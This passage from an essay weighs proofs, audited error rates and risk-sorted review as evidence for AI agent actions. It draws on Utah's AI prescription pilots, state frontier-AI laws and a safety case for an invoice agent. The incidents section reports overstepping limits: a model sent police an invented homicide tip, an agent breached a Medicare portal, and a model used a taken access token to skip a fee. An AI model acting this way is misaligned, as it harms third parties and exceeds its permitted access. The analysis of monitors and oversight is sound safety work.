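Finally, the evidence required should depend on who bears the loss and whether they can spread it. A company with $50 million can treat a 1 in 9,791 chance of losing $48,000 as a cost of $4.90. For a firm with $50,000, the same loss would take 96% of its money. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the benefit of wealth grows with its logarithm. On that assumption, the small firm should pay up to about $16 to avoid the risk, so the $10 review is worthwhile even at the average error rate. A patient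 who gets the wrong drug can't spread the harm over other patients, though money may compensate for part of it.

### Three positions

One position is that an agent should prove each action correct before taking it. Someone harmed by a wrong action isn't helped by the agent getting 9,999 others right. A proof also holds when the agent is malicious or the case is unlike anything in the tests. When an action can't be undone, evidence gathered afterwards can't prevent the harm.

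The company can prove only what it can specify, and its proofs rely on records that may be false. A strict requirement also blocks good actions, such as the payment stopped over a possible bank fee. Requiring proof for every action would limit agents to tasks for which someone can write a checker.

A second position is to accept a bounded failure rate. Its supporters can point out that the alternative to an imperfect agent is usually an imperfect person. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, the automatic monitor blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Waiting for proof can also harm people who would get no service without the agent. An audit can check whether the right party received a payment, which a proof usually can't establish.

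But the average can be good even when results are poor for a group like the 40 payments made after a change of bank details. The rate also applies only while future cases resemble past ones, and a fraudster who finds a trick that works will repeat it until the old rate is out of date.

Under the third position, the company would accept an audited error rate for routine payments and demand specific evidence for dangerous ones. This seems the best of the three for the invoice agent. In the table above, two payments of the same size differ in their chance of error by a factor of about 1,200, so treating them alike wastes money or risks fraud.

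Its weakness, which the other two don't share, is that someone has to sort the actions in advance. If phone calls were required only above $10,000, a fraudster could send five invoices for $9,600 each. A rule triggered by a change of bank details is harder to evade, but the company has to know that such changes are dangerous. Neither rule would cover an action that nobody expected the agent to take.

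### A prescription pilot in Utah

Utah is trying a version of the third position in medicine, with requirements that loosen over time. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that oversight has three stages.

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
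2. Up to the 500th patient, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The first stage can stop a wrong prescription. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that reviews in the second stage are daily, so they can find a wrong prescription, perhaps in time to call the patient. The third stage is mainly useful for estimating how often the system errs. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, the sample would contain an error in only about one week in five.

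If all of the first 500 cases were free of errors, the zero-failure bound would be

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 3/500 = 0.6%

With 95% confidence, at most about 0.6% of prescriptions would be wrong, provided that the cases are independent and later patients resemble the first 500. Among 100,000 patients, that could still be 600 wrong prescriptions. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) counts prescriptions rather than patients. Several prescriptions for one patient would not be independent, so they would support a weaker bound.

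A run of 500 without any disagreement is unlikely, though. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, physicians would object about 20 times in 500, and the chance of no objection would be less than one in 700 million. The pilot therefore needs a definition of failure that distinguishes a harmful choice of cream from one that merely differs from the physician's. Five hundred patients are also too few to reveal much about harm. If a serious reaction affected 1 patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance that none of the 500 had one.

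The loose bound is tolerable because the system's options are limited. It can offer only preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne. In Zhang's terms, the absence of oral drugs holds by construction, so it applies to every patient, including the first one after the physicians stop reviewing each case.

An earlier Utah pilot carries higher stakes. A system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for diabetes and depression, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians review its output for the first 250 patients. If they find no errors, that would bound the overall error rate at about 1.2%. It would be very weak evidence about any particular drug, because 250 patients across 192 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug, though a doctor has already prescribed the drug to each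 of these patients.

The state has also addressed who bears the loss. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with Nolla, bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm from the system's outputs. This helps move the loss from an individual patient to a company that can insure itself. Doctronic's liability is less clear. The health law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI has a doctor's responsibility, though Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

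Utah may soon put the distinction between the two kinds of evidence into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft, posted on November 24, that defines "meaningful review" of clinical AI. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count, nor does a review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. This last condition should exclude the kind of habitual approval seen in Anthropic's testers.

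By that definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot involves meaningful review. The draft allows systems without such review only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Nolla has.

### Two incidents from 2026

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was running an automated test in which it made up tasks for randomly chosen webpages and performed them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

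There was plenty of evidence about this action. The form's text alone contradicted the page, and a monitor that compared the two before submission could have detected the contradiction. But Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later, and the police heard about it on October 7 or 8. Fortunately, and through no effort of Anthropic's, detectives never acted on the tip, because a filter had removed it as spam, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports.

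The incident exposes a weakness in all three positions. One might well have been able to prove that the model obeyed its written instructions, since only the clause about destructive submissions was in doubt. One false tip among thousands of test runs would satisfy almost any target failure rate, but the people who would have borne the harm, such as a suspect or the victim's family, had not agreed to any target. Sorting actions by stakes works only if someone recognizes that submitting a form can be dangerous. A better default would be to hold any action that changes something outside the test until a rule or a person specifically permits it.

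Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases it describes into four categories. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all of these cases. As with Dubey's checks, blocking failures that the designers had already studied is weaker evidence that the tools would block new ones. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, which prevents unintended actions that require that access without anyone having to recognize them.

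In the second incident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

An agent's harness passes the agent's actions to outside tools, so it can record each request, and a website can log the requests it receives. These records help people find out what happened, but they protect a portal only if someone reads them in time. The agent's environment could have prevented the breach by allowing connections only to listed sites, or the portal could have prevented it by refusing a request that lacked permission. The portal would need to check more than whether a credential works, because someone can hold a working credential without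 having permission to use it. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, Claude took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

A limit on connections can fail too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left one evaluation environment connected to the internet. Trying to connect to the internet at the start of each run could have exposed the mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a second safeguard the company has since added, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, and blocks a flagged action before it runs. The classifier might not have flagged the false tip, because that test was supposed to use real websites.

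### What the law asks for

Several US states have passed laws requiring evidence from the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The New York law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

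An incident report covers a single event, while a framework or an audit covers a whole system, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A regulator with ten incident reports can't calculate a failure rate without also knowing how many actions the agents took. An auditor might find that a developer follows its framework without examining the one run in which an agent broke into a portal.

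Both also come too late to stop an action. The reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so even a 72-hour limit would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the false tip. The tip probably wouldn't have qualified as a critical incident anyway, since SB 53 defines those mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys rules that depend on the computation used to train a model, such as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and finds that none attaches a duty to a single use of the model. Technology isn't the main obstacle, since 15 of the 20 mechanisms the paper lists for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use already rely on technology that major providers run commercially. The mechanisms are less dependable against a determined adversary, and none is adequate against a highly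 capable state that runs the model itself. Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy more than monitoring a training run does.

Utah's draft goes further than the state laws on frontier models by assigning responsibility for individual outputs and responsibility for the system as a whole to different parties. It would presume that a clinician who acts on a wrong output met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error in that output. The presumption wouldn't protect the hospital or the developer, who could still be liable for how they selected, configured or monitored the system.

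Jurors already consider an AI's aggregate error rate when judging how blameworthy it was to ignore one of its flags. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Without any AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. That rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when the jurors also learned that half of the AI's flags are false alarms. A company that wants to defend its handling of a flagged payment should therefore record its monitor's error rates along with the flag.

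None of the frontier laws covers a company merely because it uses an agent to pay invoices. If the company wants evidence about the $48,000 payment, it has to arrange that with its vendor and its own staff.

### A safety case with both kinds of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which is similar in form, argues that the company's models from the summer of 2025 didn't pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The report's claim excludes deliberate misuse by people and milder faults such as flattery. Something like the false tip could happen without contradicting that claim, so a reader has to check what a safety case covers before relying on it.

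A safety case splits one large claim into smaller ones, so it can use both kinds of evidence, with each smaller claim supported by whichever kind suits it. Part of the case for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No payment to a recently changed account goes out before a phone call confirms it | A call record attached to each such payment | One payment without a record |
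| The calls expose at least 99% of false changes | Results of many past and practice calls | More missed changes than 1% |
| At most 0.1% of other payments are wrong | 3,000 random audits without an error | Errors in later audits |
| No payment above $50,000 goes out without a person's approval | An automatic comparison on every payment | One larger payment without approval |
| The agent in use is the one that passed the tests | A hash that comes with every response | One hash that doesn't match |

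The first, fourth and fifth claims concern every payment, so one counterexample refutes them. The other two are about rates, so one error only changes the estimate. An incident can therefore matter a lot even when failures are rare. For example, the false tip would refute a claim that test agents never submit anything to outside websites without permission, however many runs went well.

Together, the claims can support a conclusion that neither kind of evidence could support alone. A 0.1% error rate means about 10 wrong payments a month, but it sets no limit on how much money they involve. The $50,000 limit applies to each payment the agent makes by itself, but not to how many are wrong. Combined, they bound the average loss from those payments at about

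10 × $50,000 = $500,000 a month

This bound is probably far above the real figure, since most invoices are much smaller than the limit. If the company finds the bound too high, it can lower the limit to $5,000, which reduces the bound to $50,000 a month but sends more payments to employees. More audits would also reduce the bound, though slowly.

The case should also name who reads each record and how soon. For the $48,000 payment, whoever can release the money has to read the call record before the bank sends the payment. An audit can wait until the end of the month, but someone needs the authority to stop the agent if the results are bad.
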